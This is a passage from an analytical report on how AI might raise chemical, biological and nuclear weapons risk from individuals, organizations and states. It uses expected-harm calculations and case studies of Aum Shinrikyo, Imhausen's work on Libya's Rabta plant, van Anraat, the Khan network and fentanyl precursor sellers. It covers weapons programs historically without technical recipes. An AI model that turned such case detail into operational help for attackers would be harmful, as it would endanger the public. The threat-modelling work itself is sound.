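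An organization might also cause mass harm without having it as a goal. At least 43% of the attacks in START's ideological database took place during an active insurgency, where chemical weapons can serve a military purpose. Binder argues that researchers have wrongly grouped such use with terrorism, and that insurgents' chemical weapons have become more sophisticated over the past 40 years. He thinks insurgents may be able to develop these weapons further than terrorists can because they often have more resources and a more stable place to work.

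Some of the large casualty counts in START's criminal database resulted from ignorance or indifference. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal group in Hawaii released a harmful chemical in nightclubs five times. Its enterprise included a fumigation company, which gave it access to a considerably more dangerous chemical. The case shows how easily a business can provide the means for an attack, but also that a group with access to a more dangerous chemical may have limited aims. Other groups may want a weapon mainly to make threats. Righetti mentions a Chechen separatist leader who threatened to acquire biological weapons unless Russia released political prisoners.

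These cases make premise 4 easier to defend, because the premise no longer requires many organizations to want mass death. But they don't show that enough organizations would risk causing it. An insurgent group that uses a chemical weapon for local advantage may have no interest in a more destructive weapon, even if AI makes one attainable.

### Individuals, organizations and states

The fifth premise compares the tiers, so it requires a way to estimate harm from a model's abilities. Righetti offers a method for lone attackers, whom he defines as individuals or groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization. He multiplies six quantities: the number of people with suitable education and enough money, the chance they could make a virus in a laboratory, the chance they could overcome practical obstacles such as police attention, the share who would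 try, the chance an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did.

A test result changes one or more of these quantities. Suppose one trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus, and a second study finds that it helps them produce good operational plans. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. About eleven times as many people could carry out such an attack, but the risk would rise only about sevenfold, partly because most of the additional people are not trained biologists and Righetti considers them less likely to try.

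The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% interval for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their median estimates of the increase ranged from 0.1% to 0.6%. In a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. That forecast gives no separate figure for the risk from organizations.

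The main argument for putting individuals first is that there are so many of them. Righetti estimates that the world has about 150,000 people with laboratory biology PhDs and enough money to attempt an attack, compared with 20 million people with science or engineering bachelor's degrees and 200 million others. An individual who started an epidemic could also do as much damage as an organization, because an epidemic spreads by itself.

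Righetti did not run the same calculation for organizations, though. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference, and he says well-resourced groups need their own analysis. His report therefore gives reasons to worry about individuals but does not show that they would add more expected harm than organizations do.

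Large organizations are also easier to detect than individuals, because more people know about the project and can inform on it, and the group has to buy and store more. Research that Righetti cites found that lone terrorists went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the prospect of an inspection or police raid has been enough to make programs stop work, move equipment and destroy documents.

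The difference in survival time is large, but the research covered terrorist groups in general. Organizations with legal cover or their own territory might last longer. Even among the groups studied, half survived more than a year. AI could also shorten a project or reduce the number of specialists it needs, leaving fewer people who might talk.

Groups have also succeeded more often than individuals. In the version of START's ideological database that Righetti used, terrorists obtained a weapon in 45% of 581 attempts. Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts, or 26%, while everyone else, including small cells and unidentified attackers, succeeded in 48%. Many of these weapons were simple, so the figures provide little evidence about the most destructive ones. But they suggest that the advantages of belonging to a group have outweighed the greater risk of detection.

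States have the most capacity, and a small gain for a very destructive state program could outweigh a large gain for a militia. But fear of retaliation may keep a government from using what it builds. Whether AI help matters most for this tier depends on the size of each actor's gain and how likely that actor is to use the result.

### A worked example

A simple version of the method of Murray and colleagues gives the expected harm from each kind of actor:

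expected harm = number of actors × share who try × chance of success × harm per success

If AI changes only the chance of success, we can calculate the harm it adds by replacing the chance of success with the uplift in the same product. The table below uses the uplift figures from the earlier illustration. All the numbers are invented and do not refer to any particular weapon.

| Actors | Number | Share who try each year | Uplift | Deaths per success | Added deaths per year |
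|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First set** | | | | | |
| Individuals | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.9 points | 100 | 9 |
| Organizations | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 points | 1,000 | 200 |
| States | 50 | 1 in 50 | 2 points | 2,500 | 50 |
| **Second set** | | | | | |
| Individuals | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.9 points | 1,000 | 90 |
| Organizations | 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 points | 1,000 | 20 |
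| States | 50 | 1 in 50 | 2 points | 2,500 | 50 |

In the first set, ten individuals and one organization attempt an attack each year. AI adds 0.09 successes across the ten individuals and 0.2 for the organization. Each success by the organization kills ten times as many people as one by an individual, so AI adds by far the most expected deaths through organizations, followed by states and then individuals.

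The second set reverses the ranking by changing only two numbers. An individual can now do as much damage as an organization, which might happen if the harm spread by itself. Organizations are also a tenth as likely to try, because profit and survival matter more to them. Uplift is the same in both sets, so even a perfect measurement of it would not show which ranking was right.

Early detection would reduce the organizations' total. If the police stopped half of the organizations that would otherwise have succeeded, and nobody else, the organizations' total in the first set would fall from 200 to 100, still the highest of the three. The police would have to stop more than three quarters of them before states had a higher total.

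AI might also tempt more actors to try. Suppose that in the first set it doubled the number of organizations that try each year from one to two and raised their chance of success from 20% to 40%. Expected deaths from organizations would rise from 200 to 800, so AI would add 600 deaths, compared with 200 if it only raised the chance of success. The two effects multiply, so motive matters even to someone who mainly wants to know what a model can do.

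The share of organizations that would attempt mass harm is probably the hardest number to estimate. If individuals can kill 1,000 people, as in the second set, organizations add more expected deaths than individuals only if more than about one in 11,000 organizations tries each year. Nobody has a reliable count of the organizations in the tier, let alone of those that would try. Even for individuals with a science or engineering degree, Righetti's 90% interval for the share who would try runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million a year, a hundredfold range. He thinks government agencies with access to private information may be able to narrow that range.

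## Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy group with front companies

At least one organization in the middle tier, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, tried to cause mass deaths, and researchers later questioned some of the people who ran the effort. The sect spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction and had buildings, scientists, its own companies and leaders willing to spend years on the project. In 1994 and 1995 it killed about 22 people with the nerve agent sarin and injured thousands. Its biological weapons are not known to have harmed anyone.

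### From yoga school to weapons program

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the sect to a yoga studio founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s by Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara. The sect had about 4,000 members by 1989, the year the Tokyo government recognized it as a religious corporation. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

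The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) gave larger figures of 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, with about three times as many in Russia as in Japan, and more than $1 billion in assets. The membership figures are compatible with Bleek's, since they imply roughly 10,000 to 15,000 members in Japan. The subcommittee also found that the sect had recruited scientists and technicians in several countries to develop weapons. Despite its Russian following, the sect apparently never hired the Soviet weapons scientists who were short of work at the time.

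The sect first killed to protect itself. In late 1988 a follower drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. Members killed the dead man's best friend when he tried to leave, and later in 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and infant son. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle took part in such crimes. Bleek argues that each crime made the next easier to commit and made it harder for those involved to leave.

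In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament. The sect spent millions of dollars on the campaign but won hardly any votes. Asahara had long predicted an apocalypse, and after this humiliation he decided that the sect should bring it about. Within months, members released what they hoped was botulinum toxin near targets including two US naval bases, an airport and the parliament. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks.

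That autumn, police arrested three of the sect's leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The police did not know that the sect was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. The leaders assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities.

The sect resumed work on biological weapons in 1992, this time on anthrax, and Bleek attributes the timing to Asahara's whims. Further releases in 1993 again harmed no people. In April of that year Asahara began to talk about sarin in his sermons. Around the same time the sect set up front companies, real businesses that hide who is buying or why, to obtain raw materials for sarin. It avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, however, presumably because investigators could have traced an order back to the sect after an attack.

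### The attacks and their casualties

On June 27, 1994, members released sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. The casualties included a judge who was hearing a civil suit involving the sect. On March 20, 1995, during the morning rush hour, members released sarin in five cars on three Tokyo subway lines that run through Kasumigaseki, the government district.

Casualty figures for Aum's sarin attacks vary with the method of counting. For the Matsumoto attack, the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives 8 dead and 140 injured, based on criminal trial records, while the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* gives 7 dead and more than 500 injured. For the Tokyo attack, the agency counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, basing the injury figure on payments under a compensation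 law for the sect's victims. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports that a fourteenth person died from the after-effects in 2020. The START consortium must count injuries more narrowly, because its entire ideological database contains 5,845 injuries, fewer than the agency's total for these two attacks.

Few nonstate groups have hurt as many people with chemical or biological weapons as Aum Shinrikyo. *Breaking taboos* (2023), a study of why insurgents seek these weapons, counts only a handful of mass-casualty terrorist attacks with them. One was a deliberate food poisoning in Oregon in 1984 that made 751 people sick. Aum worked for years and had a far larger budget than the gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016, but its two sarin attacks together killed fewer than half as many people as he did.

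### Missed chances to intervene

Japanese police had many warnings. Several appear in *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, the most senior police official overseeing the investigation. Bleek describes the 1993 episode below, and the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ) recounts the newspaper report.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
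| Late 1989 | The Sakamoto family disappeared, and a follower of the sect gave police a tip | Police made no arrests |
| 1993 | Neighbors complained of a foul smell from one of the sect's buildings | Police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack |
| August 1994 | Police learned that an affiliate of the sect had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin | National police recognized the danger but did not raid the sect |
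| September 1994 | Police heard that fumes had killed plants near a sect facility | Police collected soil samples in October |
| November 16, 1994 | A police laboratory found traces of sarin in the soil | Senior officials could not agree on a date for a raid |
| January 1, 1995 | The *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the traces on its front page | The sect denied making sarin |
| February 1995 | Members kidnapped a man in Tokyo, who died | Police planned a raid for March 22 |

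The front companies hid the sect's purchases only for a while. Police had linked the chemicals to an affiliate within about six weeks of the Matsumoto attack, but had more trouble acting on the information. In Kakimi's account, officials worried that officers would die in a raid on a sarin plant. The police needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency and had to consult prosecutors. Only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction, and the national agency wanted to use elite investigators from Tokyo, where the sect was not known to have committed any crimes. The kidnapping gave the Tokyo police a case and was the offense used to obtain the search warrant.

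Japanese law also hindered the police. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) quotes the columnist David Ignatius, who wrote that police could not prosecute the sect for making chemical weapons because no Japanese law specifically banned the manufacture of poison gas. This helps explain why the warrant for a raid on a suspected sarin plant was based on a kidnapping.

The sect attacked the subway two days before the planned raid, apparently to create a diversion. Six members of the Tokyo police were followers, so the sect may have known the date. Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025) that the police were "completely behind" and that his bureau had not considered the sect dangerous when he took over in September 1993. By then, its members had murdered at least four people. US agencies had not noticed the group.

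Aum is a partial exception to the argument that organizations are easier to catch than individuals. Its size did produce more evidence, through purchases, smells, and accounts from neighbors and defectors. But the sect survived for about five years after its first attempted attack, while the terrorist groups in the research that Righetti cites lasted about a year on average. Legal cover probably explains some of the difference. As a recognized religion with registered companies, Aum could own compounds and buy chemicals in bulk, and the police would not enter without a specific crime in their jurisdiction.

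### How researchers learned what happened inside

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest account of the weapons programs. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the team, which included scientists, a specialist in insider threats and two Japanese researchers. They interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect, some of whom were on death row.

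The CNAS team interviewed imprisoned Aum members over about three years. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, writes that nobody seems to have questioned key members in detail about the biological program before. Japanese investigators had focused on the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

The inside account of why the biological program failed depends on what former members remembered 15 or more years later, and some of them may have had reasons to blame others. Researchers can no longer question many of the people involved because, as *The Aum Shinrikyō Executions and a Society in Denial* recounts, Japan executed Asahara and twelve followers in July 2018.

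Even so, the study is a large improvement on earlier work. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999) called the subject a case study in "the serial propagation of misinformation". The Senate investigators, for example, credited the sect with three biological agents, but Bleek concludes that it seriously pursued only two. The investigators were also unsure whether the sect had ever tried to release a biological weapon in Tokyo, though it had tried several times.

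### Why the two programs had different results

The CNAS study's main finding is that Aum's biological program failed, while its chemical program was more capable than the subway attack suggested. The study describes the reasons as complex but concludes that chemical weapons are probably more accessible to groups that want to kill large numbers of people. At the study's launch, Danzig attributed part of the difference to skill (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He said that chemists with the right training could follow written instructions, but growing bacteria took a "hands-on feel". He in effect sides with the skeptics in the dispute over tacit knowledge, at least for biology.

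Seiichi Endo, who ran Aum's biological program, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine before doing doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. But the program worked with bacteria, so the sect was much weaker in the relevant field than its members' degrees suggested. Those degrees alone would have placed it near the upper limit of the middle tier, close to the "entry-level PhD biologists" in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

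The sect might have found better-qualified people among its own members, but secrecy made that difficult. The leaders did most of the important work themselves, and ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were working on. According to the study, this protected the programs from discovery but significantly limited the skills available to them, and other groups would likely face the same tradeoff.

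Asahara's authority also had mixed effects. He could start and fund a weapons program without persuading anyone. But he gave money and power to people poorly placed to judge the work, and they often exaggerated their progress to please him. Leaders who had turned to violence persuaded, isolated or killed dissenters, which gave everyone else a strong reason to keep bad news to themselves. The sect's members went ahead with the 1990 releases even though their own tests had given no sign that the product was harmful.

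The leaders were also impatient. Bleek says they had short attention spans and little interest in technical difficulties, in both the biological program and the sect's arms purchases. Members researched earthquake machines, took an interest in giant mirrors in space, and bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium.

The study found that repeated accidents and failures did not stop either of Aum's programs, and it recommends treating a group's failed attempts as a warning rather than reassurance. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, abandoned its efforts after repeated failures and returned to bombs and hijackings. But persistence helped Aum only where it was making progress. Several years of attempts brought the sect no closer to a working biological weapon, and Asahara eventually decided that Americans had exaggerated the threat of such weapons to trick groups like his into wasting time.

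The study calls the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax" but finds that occasional enforcement, or even the expectation of it, also badly disrupted the sect's work. The 1990 arrests were for land fraud, but they still caused the sect to take apart its facilities.

### How much to blame on the organization

Rosenau (2001) concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that a large-scale biological attack is much harder than many people had claimed, and that cults may be the organizations least suited to the task. He thinks a paranoid, fantasy-prone atmosphere impairs scientific judgment. If he is right, Aum's results may understate what a more sober organization could do with similar money.

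Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) draw a similar conclusion from the sect's nuclear and chemical efforts. They blame unchecked fantasy, capricious leadership and limits imposed by the sect's ideology. Because their study includes the chemical program, it suggests poor management also held back the sect's most successful work.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) considers Aum less unusual. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, she argues that the organization and management of work constrained Aum and state programs in the same ways, and that secrecy makes these problems worse. A saner group would still have to hide, so on this view it would share many of Aum's difficulties.

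Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote in Security Debrief (2011) that only luck and "strange internal dynamics" had kept the sect from doing far more damage. Bleek, more cautiously, blames the sect's bungling about as much as the inherent difficulty of biological weapons, but he also describes so many separate obstacles that overcoming any one would probably not have been enough.

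Bucci's view is easier to defend for the chemical program, which killed people and, according to the study, was more capable than its attacks suggest. Bleek's account is more persuasive for the biological program, because if several obstacles would each have stopped the sect, one lucky break would not have been enough for it to succeed.

### Would better advice have helped?

The case bears on two premises of the argument about the middle tier: that these organizations mainly lack expertise, and that AI can supply it. On one reading, a lack of expertise held Aum back. Both programs had the same leader, the same secrecy and the same habit of flattering him, yet one produced a working weapon, so poor management alone cannot explain why the other failed. The comparison is imperfect because the programs differed in the difficulty of the science as well as in how well the staff's training suited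 it. Either way, Aum's money and buildings did not make up for what its staff could not do.

On the other reading, the sect was too badly managed to use good advice. It had already ignored some unwelcome results from its own tests. It had thousands of members and had actively recruited scientists, but it kept most of them away from the work. An accurate answer from an AI model would have gone to the few people who were involved, and they had strong reasons to tell Asahara what he wanted to hear.

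The strongest reply is that AI could be more useful to a secretive organization than to an open one with the same staff, because the secretive one makes less use of the people it has. Aum's leaders could not consult an outside specialist, or even most of their own members, without increasing the number of people who might talk. A group can get answers from a model without informing anyone else, unless the provider monitors its use. This is only an inference from Aum's structure, and it applies to expertise that can be conveyed in text, not to the practical skill that Danzig thought the biologists lacked.

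Both readings are probably partly right, which matters for threat models because an organization's ability to use advice is separate from its money and its members' degrees. Aum had much less of that ability than its resources would suggest. Zhang's proposed list of attributes includes organizational capacity, but a developer who judged capacity by headcount and premises would have rated Aum highly. Whether leaders tolerate bad news and whether the people doing the work can talk to each other may matter as much, but outsiders can rarely observe either. The CNAS team found Aum hard to assess even in retrospect, and thought that a correct but partial understanding at the time would probably have been misleading.

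One case cannot separate these causes, because there is no otherwise identical sect with a bacteriologist in charge, or with a leader who welcomed criticism, to compare with Aum. The case is also unrepresentative. Researchers studied Aum because it killed people, and groups that tried and quietly gave up have attracted much less attention. Aum is also weak evidence of how often wealthy organizations attempt mass murder, because it wanted to bring about the end of the world, a rare aim even among violent groups. A company or a cartel would have different motives, and its managers might be much better at hiring the right people and listening to them.

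## Companies that supplied or built weapons programs

Companies have helped build chemical and nuclear weapons programs. Unlike Aum, which wanted weapons for itself, the best-documented of these companies sold their skills, products or connections for profit to states or criminals who wanted the weapons or drugs.

### Imhausen-Chemie and Libya's Rabta plant

In the 1980s the West German chemical company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya's government build a poison gas factory at Rabta. The most detailed account is the West German government's report to parliament on what its agencies had learned and when (Bundesregierung 1989). Auditors found that in November 1984 Imhausen had agreed to sell know-how for a pharmaceutical plant to the Hong Kong company Pen Tsao for 32.4 million marks. German intelligence later concluded that Pen Tsao belonged to the Imhausen group, and that the group had played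 a major part in planning all 30 buildings of the Rabta plant. Time's *West Germany The Wages of Death* describes a $150 million contract, which presumably covered more than know-how, and a $12 million profit for the company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen.

Libya had plenty of money but needed foreign companies to build the plant. Firms from a dozen countries helped, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*. German and US officials agreed in January 1989 that Libya could not finish or repair the plant without help. Imhausen's sales included plans and technical data, which are closer to what an AI model can provide. But German intelligence reported that an Imhausen manager was often at the building site, and the CIA said that an employee had repeatedly given technical help there. Libya's reliance on visiting staff supports the skeptics' view that written instructions are rarely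 enough.

Accounts differ on what Hippenstiel-Imhausen admitted. Time reported that he realized soon after accepting the contract that the plant was for nerve gas. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas*, he pleaded guilty to export and tax offenses but maintained that the plant was for pharmaceuticals. Eugen Lang, the chief chemist, first denied knowing about the poison gas, then confessed he had known since 1986. A co-defendant, Rüdiger Berndt, said he had thought he was working on a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong.

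The first tip about Imhausen came in July 1985, through the West German embassy in Moscow. Specialists working on the Hong Kong project had begun to doubt its stated purpose because of the customer's special requests and the secrecy about the site. Officials found no export license applications from Imhausen, but this was little evidence either way, because exporting the know-how required no license and a company evading controls was unlikely to apply for one. The foreign intelligence service replied that Imhausen had the expertise to supply such a plant, but so did many other German companies.

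The United States named Imhausen in a diplomatic note in May 1988, and an allied intelligence service sent more specific information in July. Customs investigators worked covertly from August until the end of December, when the finance ministry ordered an open audit because press reports were about to appear. The audit found no illegal exports. Prosecutors opened a formal case on January 13, 1989, three and a half years after the Moscow tip.

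US Senator Jesse Helms blamed German officials for the delay. In *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989), he counted 24 intelligence reports on Libya's chemical weapons activity and argued that officials knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. The government blamed vague information and gaps in the law. Helms was right that there were many warnings, but many of the reports did not name a German company, and he dated the Moscow tip a year too early. The gaps in the law were also real, since it was not a crime at the time for German engineers to help build a chemical weapons plant abroad.

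### Frans van Anraat and Iraq

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq's government large quantities of a raw material for poison gas from the mid-1980s until 1988. The International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* describes him as the government's only supplier of that chemical after 1984. Iraq used the gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against its own Kurdish population, killing thousands.

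Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes. The appeals court found in 2007 that he knew Iraq was turning his deliveries into poison gas and using it in the war. He remained the sole supplier after the 1988 attack on Halabja, which killed 5,000 people. The Dutch Supreme Court treated this as evidence that he acted intentionally, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009).

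The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide. The appeals court found too little evidence even that he had knowingly accepted a reasonable chance that Iraq intended genocide. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn’t Genocide* (2007) reported that the court described him as "driven by naked greed". The courts held him responsible for helping with attacks he knew about, without finding that he shared the government's aims.

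Van Anraat's case also shows how legal responsibility differs from uplift. At his first trial, which ended in 2005, the presiding judge said van Anraat could not defend himself by arguing that the attacks would have happened anyway (Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*). Under Dutch law, an accomplice's help need only have made the crime easier. Uplift depends on what the customer could have done with the best alternative, so a supplier can be guilty and still have added little if the customer could easily have bought the same thing elsewhere. Iraq's reliance on a single trader suggests that van Anraat was hard to replace, though he may only have been convenient.

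AI would probably have done little to help either side of this trade. Iraq already had a state weapons program and needed a steady supply of material, and van Anraat needed business contacts more than technical advice.

### Workshops of the A. Q. Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, led an international network that sold Libya equipment for enriching uranium. Commercial workshops made many of the parts. According to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*, investigators identified about six important workshops, and the network had chosen each for the component it would make.

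The best known was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, in Malaysia. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, arranged its order for parts and controlled the trading company that received them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation*. SCOPE acknowledged making the parts but, as Dawn reported, said it had thought they were oil and gas equipment and had not known where they would end up. Che Lokman of SCOPE said up to 30 other Malaysian companies could have made the same components (Taipei Times, 2004).

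If that is right, the network could keep its specialized knowledge of nuclear weapons to itself and buy parts from an ordinary precision engineering workshop that had none. An AI developer monitoring how such a workshop used its model might see only routine manufacturing questions, because the danger would lie in how the customer combined the parts.

The authorities found SCOPE by tracing parts they seized in October 2003 from a ship bound for Libya. Malaysian police began investigating after CIA and MI6 officers met the head of Malaysia's Special Branch on November 10 (Malaysia Police, 2004). In 2009 the US government sanctioned SCOPE's general manager and the chief executive of its parent company, according to doc.surf's *Scomi Precision Engineering nuclear scandal*.

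A German court convicted Gotthard Lerch, an engineer who supplied Libya with equipment for the same program. The judge said Lerch knew that Libya was trying to build nuclear weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German engineer guilty of helping Libya with nukes*, but the Arms Control Association wrote that the German government could not substantiate that he was knowingly involved. Lerch had admitted advising the Libyans on a piping system for an enrichment plant. The prosecutor said Lerch served Libyan interests but did not belong to Khan's network, according to DW's *Nuclear Advice*.

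### Sellers of drug precursors

Recent US cases involve criminal customers. Amarvel Biotech, a chemical manufacturer in Wuhan, China, exported precursors for making the synthetic opioid fentanyl. The US Department of Justice said in its indictment that the company had advertised them as a "Mexico hot sale" and published records of shipments to Culiacán, the base of the Sinaloa cartel.

Zhou and Cai (2025) report in *Chinese Nationals Convicted in New York for Selling Fentanyl Precursors* that undercover US agents bought more than 440 pounds of precursors from the company. Early in 2025 a jury convicted Qingzhou Wang, its principal executive, and Yiyi Chen, its marketing manager. Prosecutors had to show that the two knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the chemicals would be imported into the United States and made into fentanyl, and the company's own advertising made it hard for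 them to claim they didn't know. The authorities also seized seven websites and cryptocurrency accounts worth about $900,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Chemical Company Executives Convicted*.

US prosecutors have charged several other Chinese companies. DEA's *China-Based Chemical Company, Its Director and Senior Employees Indicted* (2024) describes a case against Hubei Aoks Bio-Tech, its director and three senior employees, whom Chinese police said they had arrested. Five of the companies indicted in a group of Florida cases have stopped operating (US Department of Justice's *China-Based Chemical Manufacturing Companies and Employees Indicted*). These cases are weaker evidence than Amarvel's because an indictment is only an accusation.

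Enforcement has not shut down the trade. *The Storefront Loophole* (Latham, 2026) found in November that Chinese chemical companies could still advertise on US-registered marketplaces after the US government had sanctioned them, indicted them or seized their websites. Latham works for C4ADS, which researches illicit networks.

### Profit, liability and mass harm

None of these companies sought mass harm for its own ends. Aum's companies come closest, but they served a sect that already wanted to kill people. The cases are not a representative sample, because they come from export inquiries, war crimes trials and drug prosecutions, which mostly concern sellers. Still, companies with murderous aims of their own are probably rare, because a business that attacks the public is likely to lose its customers, employees and legal cover.

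A company can contribute to mass deaths without wanting them. Iraq killed thousands of people with gas made from van Anraat's deliveries, and a US prosecutor in the Florida cases said fentanyl precursors cause thousands of deaths a year in the United States. A threat model that included only companies that want to kill would miss every company described here. For suppliers, it should estimate how willing they are to sell to someone dangerous. In the formula for expected harm, the customer determines how likely an attempt is, and the company raises the customer's chance of success.

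A customer who can hire a willing company such as Imhausen gains less from AI, as does one who can hire a scientist. If stricter laws make such companies harder to find, the uplift from AI grows, at least for help that a model can give. AI could also let a company involve fewer specialists. At Imhausen, the first warning came from specialists' doubts, so replacing some of them with a model might have delayed discovery even further.

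People who sell for profit may respond to the risk of punishment, but that risk has varied enormously.

| Seller | Main offense | Sentence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippenstiel-Imhausen | Export violations and tax evasion | 5 years | Time; Los Angeles Times |
| Lang | Export violations | 16 months and a fine of more than $100,000 | Los Angeles Times |
| Berndt | Export violations | 10 months, suspended, and a $5,000 fine | Los Angeles Times |
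| Van Anraat | Complicity in war crimes | 16 years and 6 months, after a reduction for delays | International Crimes Database |
| Lerch | Export and weapons violations | 5 years and 6 months | The Jerusalem Post |
| Wang | Importing precursors and money laundering | 25 years | The Star |
| Chen | Importing precursors and money laundering | 15 years | The Star |

The Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case* reports the Imhausen sentences, and The Star's *25 years in jail for Chinese exec convicted of trafficking fentanyl ingredients* (2025) reports the Amarvel sentences. The differences in sentencing depend heavily on which laws prosecutors could use. West German prosecutors could charge Hippenstiel-Imhausen only with export and tax offenses. Dutch prosecutors could bring a war crimes case because Iraq had used the gas. Wang received the longest sentence in the table,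 even though undercover agents bought the chemicals at the center of his case.

Financial penalties have also varied. Lang gave up a bonus of 225,000 marks from the Rabta project and paid a similar sum to the tax authorities. An appeals court ordered van Anraat to repay €540,000 in profits (Prakken d'Oliveira's *Dutch businessman Van Anraat has to pay back illegally obtained profits*). These penalties came long after the sales, and they may do little to deter a seller who doubts he will be caught.

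### Four roles a company can play

A company can be a knowing supplier, a negligent supplier, a front company or a legitimate business with a malicious insider. These roles differ in who knows about the harmful purpose and whose resources the weapons program can use.

| Role | Who knows the purpose | Resources to include in the threat model | Who might stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing supplier | The customer, the company's managers and perhaps some employees | The customer's and the company's combined | Employees who object, or outside investigators |
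| Negligent supplier | The customer | The customer's, plus what it buys from the company | The company itself, once someone warns it |
| Front company | The people who control it | Those of the people who control it | Anyone who identifies them |
| Legitimate company with a malicious insider | One employee or a small group | Whatever the insider can use unnoticed | The employer |

When a supplier knows it is helping to build a weapon, a threat model should treat the supplier and its customer as one actor. Libya had money and wanted a weapon, and Imhausen had chemists and engineers. Judged separately, Libya would have seemed to lack the skill to make poison gas, and Imhausen would have seemed to lack a reason to make it. A company like Imhausen can also pass many customer checks honestly, because it does make chemicals. AI may help it with technical work outside its usual field, while the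 customer pays for the project.

A negligent supplier fails to notice what it should have. It has no reason to get around a model's safeguards, so a clear warning may be enough to stop it. German intelligence doubted that two large companies that supplied Rabta had known what their products were for. After the scandal, Germany made it a serious crime to help programs for weapons of mass destruction, even through recklessness. The government also warned the companies it had linked to Rabta that Libya might try to buy equipment for a second plant (Bundesregierung, *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen*, 1996).

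Carelessness is hard to distinguish from innocence or from concealed knowledge. In 1993 German prosecutors dropped a case against an exporter that had sold Libya machinery worth about 3.4 million marks, after finding no sign that the suspects knew of any link to a chemical weapons plant. SCOPE might have been innocent or negligent if its account was true, and a knowing supplier if it was false. An AI provider could also be a negligent supplier if it ignored signs that a customer was using its model for a weapon.

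A threat model for a front company should describe its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, and anyone else who directs its work, because the company's own size and history reveal little about the threat. The company may have an office and a bank account but no scientists, while the people behind it have a laboratory and millions of dollars. Those people are not always on the buyer's side. Aum's front companies served the buyer, but Pen Tsao was unusual because the seller, Imhausen, controlled it.

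An insider, by contrast, has access to a well-equipped company but little control over it. The closest of these corporate cases is Salzgitter, a largely state-owned company, though it is not a clear example. According to German intelligence, its staff supplied plans for Rabta. But Helms said that 45 of its engineers had designed the plant and that this was an open secret, and Hippenstiel-Imhausen called Salzgitter a subcontractor (Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *West German Admits He Helped Libya with Plant*). If they were right, the company was closer to a knowing supplier. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters is a better example of an insider, though he worked for the US government.

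A threat model for an insider should count only the resources that person can use unnoticed. Like Aum's leaders, an insider cannot safely ask most colleagues for help, so AI may be especially useful. But the employer wants to prevent the misuse and could help detect it if it can see how its staff use AI models. A company that knowingly supplies a weapons program would not help, because its managers would have strong reasons to hide the records.

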